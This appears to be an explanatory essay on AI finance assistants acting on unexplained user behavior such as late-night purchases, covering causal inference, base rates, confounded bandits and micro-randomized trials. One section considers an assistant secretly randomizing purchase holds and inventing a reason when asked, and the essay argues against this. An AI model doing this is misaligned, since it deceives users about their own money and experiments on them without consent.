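# Acting on behavioral patterns without knowing their causes

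## The problem of a pattern without a reason

An AI assistant that remembers past conversations, or has access to a person's bank account or calendar, can find patterns in what the person does, but it usually has far less evidence about why they do it. Its developers therefore have to decide whether it should use a pattern it can't explain to change the help it offers, tell the person about the pattern, or leave it alone. Doctors have long faced a version of this problem when a scan shows something they weren't looking for. The problem is less innocent in online shops, where a seller can profit from knowing when a customer is likely to buy without knowing why.

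In the night-purchase example, a user links a bank account to an assistant and asks for help saving a little more each month. The assistant finds in the transactions that the user makes most of their online purchases after 11 p.m. The user has never mentioned this, and nothing in the account explains it.

### Five causes for the same purchases

At least five ordinary explanations fit, and each calls for a different response.

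- The user works night shifts. Eleven at night is then the middle of the working day, and the purchases are no more impulsive than anyone else's lunchtime shopping. The assistant might move its reminders to hours when the user is awake. Otherwise it should leave the timing alone.
- The user has insomnia and low mood, lies awake, and buys things. A delay before checkout might help here. So might a conversation about sleep, if the user wants one. Budgeting tips alone would miss the trouble.
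- The user has small children and does the household's shopping once they are asleep. Nothing is wrong, and any extra step eats into the one free hour of the day. The useful thing would be to have the shopping list ready by 10:45.
- A favorite store cuts its prices at midnight and the user waits up for it. These purchases already are a savings plan. Help would mean tracking the prices.
- The bank collects the day's card payments and time-stamps them in one batch at 11:30 p.m. The user bought everything at lunch. The only thing that needs correcting is the assistant's reading of the record.

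A rule that makes people wait before buying is a good test of how much the cause of a spending pattern matters. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), published when it launched account linking, includes two examples. A sample savings plan based on a user's linked accounts caps shopping at $300 a month and adds that "anything over $75 waits 24 hours before buying." The sample answer for a user without linked accounts sets a 48-hour wait, on the grounds that friction "cuts emotional purchases."

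That reason fits one of the five causes. Someone who shops because they can't sleep might be glad of the delay, but the discount hunter would come back the next day to find the sale over, and the parent would have to find another free hour. The user asked for help and can drop any rule in the plan, so a bad guess does little damage. Still, the plan was based on fourteen weeks of transactions, and the user was never asked about the shopping.

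An assistant could tell some of the five causes apart from the transaction records. Batch stamping is the easiest to catch. If a sandwich shop that closes at five has an 11:30 p.m. charge, the timestamp shows when the bank processed the charge. Discounts would show up as a cluster of purchases at one store. Night shifts might show in the timing of fares and meals, or in the name of the employer. Insomnia and sleeping children are much harder to separate, because in both cases an adult at home buys ordinary things between eleven and one. The causes can also combine, since plenty of night-shift workers sleep badly, and there are other possible causes, such as a partner using the card.

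### Terms

A pattern is a regularity in a person's recorded behavior that helps predict what they will do, whatever its cause. The assistant sees only the records, not the behavior. If the bank stamps payments in batches, the timestamps are regular but useless for predicting when the user shops. The cluster of nighttime payments would then not be a pattern, but it would look the same to the assistant as if the user really shopped at night.

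A cause produces the pattern, so changing the cause would change the behavior. If the night-shift worker's schedule causes the midnight purchases, moving the worker to days should change when the purchases happen. A causal claim is stronger than a forecast, since an assistant might predict next Tuesday's midnight purchase quite well without knowing how a reminder at 10:45 would affect it.

A confounder is an unseen factor that influences two observed things and makes one look like the cause of the other. Suppose the user also tends to write gloomy messages on the days with late purchases. Night shifts could be causing both, by wearing the user out and by pushing the shopping past 11 p.m., while making it look as if low mood drives the shopping. In that case, cheering the user up would not change the purchases.

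An inference is a conclusion about a person that goes beyond what they said or the records contain. "Most of your online purchases fall after 11 p.m." summarizes the record. "You shop when you're feeling low" is an inference, and a shaky one, since different states of mind can lead to the same purchase.

An assistant acts on a pattern when it lets the pattern change what it does, surfaces the pattern when it tells the person about it, and ignores the pattern when it lets it affect nothing it does or says. An assistant that never mentions the late purchases but changes its savings advice because of them is therefore acting on the pattern, not ignoring it. An assistant can also act on a pattern and surface it together, as when it moves a reminder and explains why. Acting silently worries people more, with some reason, because the user then has no chance to explain the pattern, for example by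 saying that they work nights.

Engineers and ethicists use "exploit" to mean different things. In machine learning, exploitation is the counterpart of exploration. A program that must choose repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards, as in the textbook case of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, explores when it tries an option to learn about it and exploits when it picks the option that has worked best so far. An assistant that has learned that its user reads reminders at 10:45 p.m., and sends them then, is exploiting in this sense, and nobody objects. In ethics, to exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them. A store that times its offers for the hour when a sleepless customer is least able to refuse is exploiting in both senses, and cases like this lead people to confuse the two. An engineer can truthfully report that a system "exploits late-night behavior" without saying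 whether anyone is worse off.

Here "exploit" has only an ethical sense, which is to act on a pattern for someone else's gain and against the person's interest. "Act on" is the neutral term.

### What assistants can now observe

Almost everything the night-purchase example needs is already on sale. OpenAI opened financial account linking in ChatGPT to US subscribers on its Pro plan on May 15, 2026, and to the cheaper Plus plan on June 25. The feature's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, now lists the Free and Go plans as well. The links run through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and cover more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and liabilities. Users can separately add their credit report from the credit bureau Experian. ChatGPT can't see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts.

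Anthropic followed on November 5, 2026, with a beta for US subscribers on three paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), Claude sees the bank's name; each account's name, type and last four digits; balances; credit limits; and up to two years of transactions. Access is read-only and again goes through Plaid. Claude sees less than ChatGPT does. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* that it cannot see investment holdings, trades, interest rates or loan terms, and that balances may lag. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Google's Gemini can also analyze spending through the company's Wallet app.

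Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the hour of a purchase among the data its feature reads. Dates are enough to find shopping that clusters after payday or on weekends. To find a cluster after 11 p.m., the assistant would need reliable times from the bank or another source, such as order confirmations in a linked mailbox. The batch-stamping explanation therefore deserves more weight than it might first seem to, because a time that passes through several companies' systems could pick up an error in any of them.

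The two products differ more in what they keep. ChatGPT saves details the user has shared, such as a savings goal or a debt to parents, for use in later conversations. OpenAI calls these financial memories, and users can view and delete them. When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but the conversation history stays until the user deletes it. An old chat could therefore still contain a remark like "you tend to shop late at night" after the transactions behind it have been deleted.

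Claude seems to retain less from finance chats than ChatGPT does. Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank* reports Anthropic as saying that Claude's memory and later searches exclude, by design, any chat in which it has used data from linked accounts. Era sells a rival service with a memory, so it has an interest in the contrast. If the description is right, Claude in the night-purchase example would retain neither a suspicion about the user's sleep nor the user's explanation from one finance chat to the next. A user who said "I work nights" while discussing the bank account might have to say it again next month, whereas ChatGPT could store it.

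Anthropic doesn't train its models on conversations in the finance hub, the part of Claude for linked accounts, while OpenAI applies the user's overall ChatGPT training setting.

It is harder to tell what the assistants point out without being asked. News reports describe Claude as flagging duplicate charges and creeping bills, which sounds unprompted. Anthropic's wording is narrower. It says that if the user asks whether anything looks off, Claude can point to duplicate charges, unexpected fees or a bill that has crept up all year. These are all billing faults rather than habits of the user. OpenAI goes further, promising help to "spot patterns," and ChatGPT's dashboard displays spending and upcoming payments without the user having to ask.

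ChatGPT also has scheduled tasks, which run without the user present. Some monitor the web or apps the user has linked and, the technology site 9to5Mac reports, send a notification "only when there is something worth reporting." This description covers connected apps in general and doesn't mention bank accounts, but it does mean that ChatGPT has to judge what to bring to the user's attention. The tasks replace an earlier feature, Pulse, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* draws the lesson from it that proactive features are most useful when they are personalized, action-oriented and steerable by the user. One use the company suggests is a daily briefing based on past chats, which gives an assistant a regular occasion to bring up things nobody asked about.

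The companies' commercial interests affect the risk of exploitation. Anthropic runs no ads or sponsored recommendations in the feature and offers no cards or loans of its own. OpenAI plans to let users apply for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT, in partnership with the software company Intuit. This brings a party with something to sell closer to users' patterns, though it isn't itself exploitation.

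Even the plain record is easy to misread. In OpenAI's sample plan, dining came to about $1,620 between February 1 and May 9, or roughly $500 a month. The plan lists savings of $150 to $250 a month from a $450 cap on dining, but the cap would save only about $50 at that rate of spending.

### Patterns from chance, and patterns with a likely innocent cause

An assistant with two years of transactions can test many pairs for a link, such as dining and Mondays, taxis and rain, or clothes and the week after payday. Some pairs will look connected by chance alone, and the more pairs the assistant tries, the more of these chance connections it should expect.

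Suppose someone tests 20 pairs of unrelated variables at the common 5% level, accepting a connection if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false pattern. With 100 pairs, that chance exceeds 99%.

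One remedy is a stricter test. If the assistant divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairings and requires each to meet 0.25%, the chance of any false pattern among the 20 falls to just under 5%, but the assistant will miss more of the real ones. Another remedy, well suited to two years of data, is to look for patterns in the first year and test those that pass on the second. A false pattern has a 5% chance of passing each test, and so a 0.25% chance of passing both, which makes the overall risk the same. Real patterns can also fail this check, for instance if the user changed jobs in between.

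Both remedies assume that somebody has counted the comparisons. An assistant that reads through the transactions and mentions whatever stands out has kept no count, and then nobody can correct for it. The user's question makes a difference here. "Is that more than usual?" calls for one comparison. "Does anything look off?" invites any number of them. (A duplicate charge is safe either way, because the user can check it against a receipt.)

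A pattern can be perfectly real and still be weak evidence of trouble. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of users have a harmful cause behind their spending, such as insomnia with low mood. Late-night purchases cluster in 80% of them. They also cluster in 20% of everyone else, thanks to shift work, children and midnight sales. Out of 1,000 users:

| | Night cluster | No night cluster | Total |
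|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cause | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No harmful cause | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 users with the cluster, 40 have the harmful cause, or about 17%. An assistant that treated all 230 as troubled would be wrong in about five of every six cases. This mistake is easy to make because "80% of troubled users shop late" sounds like "80% of late shoppers are troubled." The gap between 80% and 17% comes from the base rate, which is how common the harmful cause is among all users. If 20% of all users had the harmful cause and nothing else changed, 50% of those with the cluster would have it.

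The cluster raises the probability from 5% to 17%, while the probability for users without it is about 1%. A second sign of the same strength, say messages sent at 2 a.m., would raise 17% to about 46% if the two signs were independent within each group. They probably aren't, since a nurse who works nights both shops and texts at 2 a.m. The second sign therefore largely repeats the first, and an assistant that counts them separately will become overconfident.

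Developers of these assistants can't simply look up the base rate, either. Figures from users of older budgeting apps may not carry over, because the people now linking accounts are different. Ehsan cites Plaid data in which nearly two-thirds of US users who linked accounts to AI assistants had never used a Plaid-powered finance app. How much weight a 17% chance deserves also depends on what the assistant would do with it. It might well justify an optional question about what the user would find helpful, but it's a poor reason to put a 24-hour hold on 230 people's shopping.

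## When a prediction is enough, and when the effect of acting must be known

An assistant can sometimes help using only a prediction. If it knows that a user usually shops at 11 p.m., it can have the shopping list ready by then without knowing why the user shops at that hour. A 24-hour hold on purchases is harder to justify, because it helps only if it changes what the user buys, and the assistant can't tell whether it will from a prediction of what the user would buy without the hold.

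### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the difference with two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. Data about rain would help both, but the policymaker facing the drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The one with the umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

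They put this into a formula. Let x be the action, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action then changes the payoff by

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂x)

The term ∂π/∂x is what the action is worth with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is worth a lot in the rain and is a nuisance in sunshine, so calculating this term requires a forecast of Y. The rest of the formula multiplies how much the outcome matters, ∂π/∂Y, by how much the action changes the outcome, ∂Y/∂x. Estimating ∂Y/∂x takes causal evidence. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂x is zero and the decision is a pure prediction problem. The rain dance is a pure causal problem because, if we ignore the dancers' fee, dancing is worth nothing except through the rain it brings, which makes ∂π/∂x zero.

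A forecast can use any information that makes it more accurate, even if that information has no causal effect on the outcome. The time a user plugs in their phone may be a good predictor of when they fall asleep, although charging a phone doesn't cause sleep.

A prediction is enough to decide whether to hold notifications during a user's usual sleep hours, just as a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Because a loud notification can wake the user, the prediction should be about whether they would be asleep if the phone stayed quiet. Suppose that waking a sleeping user does ten times as much harm as making an awake user wait until morning for a message that isn't urgent. Holding the message is then the better choice whenever the chance that the user is asleep exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, regardless of why they sleep at those hours.

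Delaying purchases to reduce spending is worthwhile only if the delay helps users enough to justify the annoyance. Suppose the delay costs every user $5 in annoyance, is worth $20 to users whose late shopping has a harmful cause, and does nothing for anyone else. In the invented population of 1,000 users, about 17% of those with a night cluster had such a cause, so the average delay for that group is worth about $3.50 and costs $5. Forecasting the next late purchase more accurately would not change this loss of about $1.50 per user.

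Other things an assistant might do sort in the same way:

| Action | What the assistant has to get right | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Hold notifications during usual sleep hours | When the user is asleep | Umbrella |
| Have the shopping list ready by 10:45 p.m. | When the user shops | Umbrella, unless the list itself leads to more shopping |
| Set aside money in the budget for a yearly insurance bill | When the bill comes and how large it is | Umbrella |
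| Warn that the balance will fall below zero on Friday | The balance on Friday, and what the user does after a warning | Both |
| Make purchases wait 24 hours to cut spending | How much less the user spends because of the wait | Rain dance |
| Send a cheerful message on a gloomy day to cut spending | Whether mood drives the spending, and whether the message lifts it | Rain dance |

Even when a prediction is enough to act on, knowing the cause helps the assistant judge how long the forecast will last. If a user moves from night shifts to day shifts, last month's sleep forecast is immediately wrong. An assistant that knows about the shifts can ask about the new schedule, while one that knows only the pattern has to notice the change from later data and may get a few nights wrong first.

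### How rare are umbrellas?

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues think that very few real problems are like the umbrella decision, where a prediction is enough. They examined systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They gathered 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight consequential ones, including COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They say they found no problem in which one could pick the best intervention without causal modeling.

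A prediction may not be enough to decide how to act, for two main reasons. First, people with the same predicted outcome can respond differently to the same help. One student may be likely to drop out because of bad grades and another because the family is moving to a different city, and tutoring will keep only the first in school. Second, a decision based on a prediction can change the predicted outcome. A court that sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely.

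The two groups disagree most directly about hip and knee replacements, which Kleinberg and colleagues used as their main real-world example of a prediction problem. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year has suffered it for nothing. They trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In their simulation, giving the highest-risk patients' operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile surgeries a year and redirect $158 million, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

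Wang and colleagues point out that this is nearly four patients wrongly turned away for each futile operation averted. They also object that the model predicts who will die, not who will benefit. Someone who survives the year may have had severe complications, recovery times differ, and some patients would accept a high risk of dying for a chance at less pain. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by checking signs of how much a patient stood to gain, such as doctor's visits for joint pain and joint injections. They found that these didn't vary much with predicted risk. That check gives evidence about the average patient in each risk group but doesn't show what a particular patient would choose. Wang and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker if the proposal covers only the riskiest 1%, of whom 43.5% died, according to the original paper's table.

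In the umbrella formula, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the payoff function is known, and much of the dispute depends on that assumption. Everyone already knows the causal fact that umbrellas keep people dry, so only the forecast is missing. Surgeons know a good deal about what a new hip does for patients on average, but less about what it will do for a particular patient. For an assistant, the useful question is therefore whether the effect of its action is already known. Silencing a phone is known to keep it from waking anyone. The effect of a 24-hour wait on a given user's shopping is unknown, and no amount of transaction data from months without waits will show it directly.

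On that reading, Wang and colleagues are right about most of the decisions they studied, but their finding applies poorly to an assistant's small conveniences. They chose their eight cases for how much was at stake and how widely institutions used them. Courts and employers rarely face a decision as simple as whether to silence a phone, while an assistant may make hundreds of them. Wang and colleagues do not object to a travel agency predicting who is about to take a vacation and advertising to them, because little harm follows if the agency is wrong. They accept this even though the ad's value to the agency depends on its effect, since it is worth nothing unless it changes what people book. Low stakes can therefore excuse an assistant for not knowing the effect of an action, but holding a parent's grocery order for 24 hours is much worse than showing someone an unwanted travel ad.

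Even an accurate forecast can do harm once somebody acts on it. Wang and colleagues cite an algorithm for predicting hospital readmission that learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals tended to send asthma patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the forecast to send them home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

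Other forecasts come true because of the decisions based on them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a 2025 paper on medical prediction, concludes that developers should focus less on how well a model predicts and more on how its use changes treatment and what happens to patients. The same problem could arise when an assistant manages notifications. Suppose it decides that a user is asleep from eleven to seven and holds every message. The user then answers no messages during those hours, which seems to confirm the prediction. If the user was awake and hoping to hear from a sister abroad, the assistant wouldn't find out, because it held the messages the user might have answered. It needs other evidence, such as whether the user picks up the phone, or it has to let a message through now and then.

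### The greedy casino

Sometimes a person's own inclination can be a clue to the cause of their behavior, even though nobody observes that cause. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) use an imaginary casino to prove that this can happen.

A casino is about to install two new slot machines. By watching its customers, it has learned to predict which machine a gambler will choose from the combination of whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know this. Half of them are drunk, the lights blink half the time, and all four combinations are equally common. The machines can detect whether a gambler is drunk, and the casino programs them so that whichever one the gambler is drawn to pays badly.

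| Gambler | Lights | Drawn to | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Someone counting wins on the casino floor sees gamblers win 15% of the time, the average of 10%, 10%, 20% and 20%. The rate is the same at both machines, so neither looks better.

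The law in this story requires a payout of at least 30%. State inspectors pay randomly recruited players to play a randomly chosen machine, and record the results. Each machine then pays the average of its whole column, which is 30%. The casino passes inspection while paying its ordinary customers half the legal minimum.

A gambler who always plays the machine they are *not* drawn to wins 45% of the time, the average of 50%, 50%, 40% and 40%. Nobody has to measure drunkenness or look at the lights to work this out. Half the gamblers are drawn to machine 2, and they win 15% of the time there. When the inspectors send people to machine 2 at random, the overall rate is 30%. If w is the rate at which people drawn to machine 1 win on machine 2, then

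0.30 = 0.5 × w + 0.5 × 0.15

and w is 0.45. The answer needs both sets of data. Counting wins on the casino floor gives only the 15%, and random assignment gives only the 30%.

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call these levels of knowledge seeing, doing and imagining. The 15% comes from seeing what people do, and the 30% comes from doing something to them. The 45% belongs to imagining, because it concerns what would have happened if people who were about to play one machine had played the other.

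The usual programs for learning which slot machine pays best fail in this casino because they compare the machines' average payouts, which are identical. In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard program ended up about 150 wins short of a player who always picked the better machine. Random picking would do just as badly, since it wins 30% of plays instead of 45%, or 15 fewer wins in every 100. A version that also took account of which machine the gambler was about to choose fell short by 11 wins. A third version, which also started with the data from the casino floor, fell short by only about 1.

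With different payouts, the machine that wins more often when gamblers choose for themselves can win less often under random assignment. In a second example from the same paper, gamblers who choose machine 1 win 40% of the time and those who choose machine 2 win 15%. Under random assignment, machine 1 wins 35% of the time and machine 2 wins 37.5%. The best policy is again for gamblers to play the machine they are not drawn to. By the paper's payout rates, this wins 60% of the time for people drawn to machine 1 and 30% for people drawn to machine 2.

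The example shows that an inclination can carry usable information about a cause that nobody has observed. Whether to follow the inclination or resist it depends on the case, and somebody has to find out by trying both. The example doesn't show that people should distrust their instincts in general, because Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl chose the payouts, and the gamblers' instincts would have been excellent if the payouts had been swapped.

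In the night-purchase example, a full basket at 11:40 p.m. may be more informative than the hour. It could reflect a bad night or a good sale. To find out whether a pause helps at that moment, an assistant would have to offer one on some occasions when the user is about to pay, leave it out on others, and compare how the user feels about the purchases a week later. Trying the pause on randomly chosen evenings, including those when the user didn't want to buy anything, would answer a different question, much as the inspectors did.

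An assistant that sees only bank transactions can't easily do this, because its record shows the purchases that went through but not the ones the user decided against. It would need access to the shop or the browser, or the user would have to tell it "I'm about to buy something."

### High risk and high response

A treatment effect is the difference an action makes to an outcome. For a user with characteristics x, let Y(1) be the outcome if the assistant acts and Y(0) the outcome if it doesn't. The risk is the expected value of Y(0), and the treatment effect is the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0). A forecast trained on users who have never been asked to wait estimates the risk but provides no information about Y(1).

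The people most likely to do something can be different from the people an intervention would help most. Suppose a night-shift worker has a 95% chance of shopping after 11 p.m. next Tuesday, with or without a waiting rule. A user with insomnia has a 50% chance, which the rule would cut to 30%. An assistant that ranks users by risk puts the shift worker first, even though the rule would have no effect on that person, and may never reach the user it could help.

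Companies trying to keep customers usually predict who is about to leave and send those people an offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test whether those customers are the ones worth targeting. A membership organization in North America added a gift to its renewal letter for some members and not others. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts.

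In both cases, Ascarza compared customers who got the offer with customers who didn't, and used machine learning to estimate how the offer's effect varied with what the company already knew about each customer. A company would first try the offer on a random sample of customers, then send it to the remaining customers who resemble those it worked on.

Choosing customers by how they would respond to a retention offer, instead of by their risk of leaving, lowered the rate of departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the award committee's statement in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*. In some instances, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave. In an earlier study by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations*,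 advice about cheaper phone plans also increased departures.

The companies randomized the offers, but they didn't test the two targeting rules against each other on new customers. According to *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”* (Grewal, 2019), the comparison came from simulations on the experiments' data. This method is reasonable because randomization ensures that the data include customers of every kind both with and without the offer, but it assumes that future customers will respond as the sampled ones did.

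High-risk people are sometimes good targets. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecommunications company picked customers who were likely to leave and put a random subset of them on a list to be called. Departures fell by 1.9 percentage points from a baseline of 17.2%, so the company kept about one additional customer for every 53 it listed. Calling likely leavers worked on average, but the experiment can't show whether calling some other group would have worked better, since the company chose only among likely leavers. The result is consistent with Ascarza's conclusion that the riskiest customers aren't *necessarily* the best targets.

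An assistant could make the same mistake with more personal information by giving the most help to the user with the most alarming pattern. If nothing the assistant can do changes that pattern, the user gets repeated interventions and no benefit, while someone with a milder pattern and an easily fixed problem gets no help.

### Randomizing prompts to the same person

Ascarza's companies learned by comparing people who got an offer with people who didn't. An assistant deals with the same user day after day and can learn more from each one. In a micro-randomized trial, software repeatedly chooses at random whether to send the same person a prompt, often several times a day. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a 2025 review, contrasts this with an ordinary randomized trial, which measures the average effect of a whole intervention on some distant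 outcome. A micro-randomized trial measures what happens soon after each prompt and can show how the effect changes with time and circumstances.

In the night-purchase example, the assistant would flip a coin at 10:45 every evening. On heads it would send a reminder of the month's savings goal, and on tails it would send nothing. It would then record what the user spends before going to bed. After two months it would compare average spending on evenings with and without a reminder.

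The coin flip lets the assistant learn what the reminder does without knowing why the user shops late. Heads is as likely as tails on a night when the user is low and can't sleep, on a night with a midnight sale, or after a hard shift. Over enough evenings, these influences and any that nobody has thought of are spread about equally between heads and tails nights, so any lasting difference between the averages comes from the reminder.

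It can take many evenings to measure the effect of a reminder. Suppose the user's spending varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of $40. With 30 evenings with the reminder and 30 without, the standard error of the difference is 40 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about $10, so a true saving of $10 an evening would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 400 users, the standard error falls to about 50 cents, if the evenings are independent of one another. But the result is then an average over users. A saving of $1.70 an evening could mean that everybody spends slightly less, or that one user in six spends $10 less and the others don't respond. To tell these apart, the researchers have to look at how the effect differs between kinds of users and kinds of evenings, which takes more data.

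The assistant also has to choose how long to measure spending. A 24-hour wait on Monday may only move the purchase to Tuesday. If the trial counts only Monday's spending, that delay will look like a saving.

One of the best-known trials of this kind tested HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first version, in which 37 adults wore activity trackers for 42 days. Up to five times a day, at times the users had picked, the app randomized whether to send a suggestion tailored to the user's situation, for a maximum of 210 randomizations per person. The app sent nothing to people who were already walking.

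Klasnja and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported in 2019 that a suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by about 35, or 14%, from an average of 253. The result fell just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The increase was 66% at the start of the study and then shrank. An assistant that tested a reminder for one week and then adopted it permanently would therefore greatly overestimate its lasting effect.

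Later versions ran longer. HeartSteps II, described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, randomized walking suggestions, prompts to break up long periods of sitting, and morning messages for a full year. The data still had gaps. In 2025, *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* modeled ten individual participants, selected on the condition, among others, that less than 40% of their key measurements were missing.

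*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a trial of an activity app with cardiac rehabilitation patients. Twice a day for about three months, the app has a 50% chance of suggesting activity, decided at random. The researchers use the results to build a simulated environment and to set a learning program's starting assumptions about each participant in the next trial. The program can then start with a rough estimate of the prompts' effects and correct it for each person as data comes in.

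Recent results give good reason to test prompts before relying on them. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, a 2026 trial among people with high blood pressure, tailored notifications increased app use but neither increased activity in the short term nor reduced salt intake. The researchers suggest that the extra app use may have contributed to longer-term improvements, but they haven't tested this. A company that judged its notifications by how often people opened the app would have concluded right away that these worked.

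The *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) also found that more activity did not always bring a detectable benefit. Over five weeks, students practiced therapeutic skills with an AI tool. The tool then randomly assigned whether they got AI feedback and whether they reflected on particular utterances or on the whole session. Reflecting on utterances without feedback made students write more but didn't detectably raise their ratings of how much they had learned. Feedback with reflection on the whole session didn't clearly change the ratings either. Feedback combined with reflection on utterances raised them by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29).

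An assistant that tried the two changes one at a time could have dropped both. But the ratings cover only 91 of the 171 practice sessions, and students who rated a session may have got more out of it than those who didn't.

Other trials randomize the factors an assistant would want to know about. *Personalizing digital mental health* randomized both the kind of text message and the time of day it was sent, every day for 60 days, and asked people to rate their mood three hours later. Because the hour was random, the researchers can separate the effect of a message at 4 p.m. from whatever else tends to happen in people's lives at that time. The protocol in *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* randomly rotates three kinds of reminder across mealtimes, partly to see whether people get used to them.

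*Feasibility of mHealth Strategies to Promote Use of Wrist-Worn Alcohol Biosensors* describes a plan to send no message a third of the time, to learn when it may be best to stay quiet. An assistant that speaks up every time it sees a pattern collects no evidence about what happens when it stays quiet.

### What randomizing without consent would cost

The participants in HeartSteps II agreed to take part and received payment, and a university ethics board approved the study. An assistant with millions of users could randomize its actions without telling anybody, as software companies routinely do with their products. For small choices, such as whether a reminder comes at 9:45 or 10:45, a general notice and an off switch seem sufficient. An assistant needs the user's agreement before it randomly withholds a purchase or an overdraft warning.

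The most obvious harm of doing it secretly is to the user. On about half the evenings, the assistant gives them whichever option turns out to be worse, and it does this to learn something, which they didn't ask it to do. A parent could lose an hour to a random hold without knowing they were part of an experiment.

Secrecy would also put the assistant in an awkward position once the user noticed. Someone whose purchases have to wait on Monday but go straight through on Tuesday will ask why. The assistant could make up a reason, but that would be lying to the user about their own money. If it admits that the choice was random, the user may wonder which of its other suggestions were random too.

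The data would also be less reliable. Users who find a hold arbitrary can switch to a card that the assistant can't see. Their recorded spending then drops on the evenings with a hold, so the hold appears to work. Users who have agreed to the trial have less reason to avoid the hold and can mention the other card.

Asking also has drawbacks. The people who say yes may be more patient or more worried about money than those who say no, so the result may not hold for everyone. People who know about the trial may also shop more carefully all month. That would change the averages for both sets of evenings, but the coin would still make the comparison between them fair, because the method doesn't depend on keeping the trial secret.

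The request can be short: "Shall I send the savings reminder on a random half of your evenings for the next two months, so we can see whether it helps?" The user should also choose what counts as helping. Spending is the easiest to measure, but a parent who does the household's shopping at 11 p.m. may want to finish by 11:20 rather than spend less.

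## What behavior shows about what a person wants

An assistant could learn from a perfectly run coin-flip trial that its reminder cuts a user's evening spending by $10 and still not know whether the user is better off. The user may have skipped purchases they would have regretted, or gone without things they wanted. Bank records don't show what the user thought of a purchase a week later.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) define an inversion problem as one where the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that nobody has measured and that must be inferred from behavior. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long a sound takes to come back, and needs physics, including the temperature and salinity of the water, to turn that time into a distance. Behavior has to be translated into a mental state in a similar way, but people tend to skip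 this step because the reason for a purchase seems obvious.

### The smart pantry

Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that records what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The milk never runs out, and the pantry sometimes orders something new that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't stop eating Doritos once they are within reach, and so has kept only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects how quickly the bags run out and orders bigger ones, then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to and isn't sure the pantry is worth having.

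The pantry in the story goes wrong by treating what the owner eats as what the owner wants. This makes no difference with milk, where the two are the same. The pantry's forecasts are good, since the owner does eat what it orders. Nobody is cheating the owner either, as the manufacturer only wants customers to enjoy the pantry enough to buy another or tell their friends.

Someone who loves a snack but keeps buying it in small bags, which usually cost more per ounce, may be rationing it. The pantry treated the small bags as a low estimate of demand, which later data corrected.

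Kleinberg et al. distinguish inversion from the familiar engineering problem of balancing several goals. A route planner can trade driving time against fuel because it can measure both. The pantry cannot measure how much its owner wants to cut down, so it cannot weigh that desire against what the owner eats.

Programs that learn from experts can also learn their mistakes. A program trained on radiologists' readings learns to imitate even those made at the end of a shift, when errors may be as much as 25% more common. A hospital would rather have the readings the radiologists would give when rested.

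### Two night shoppers with the same record

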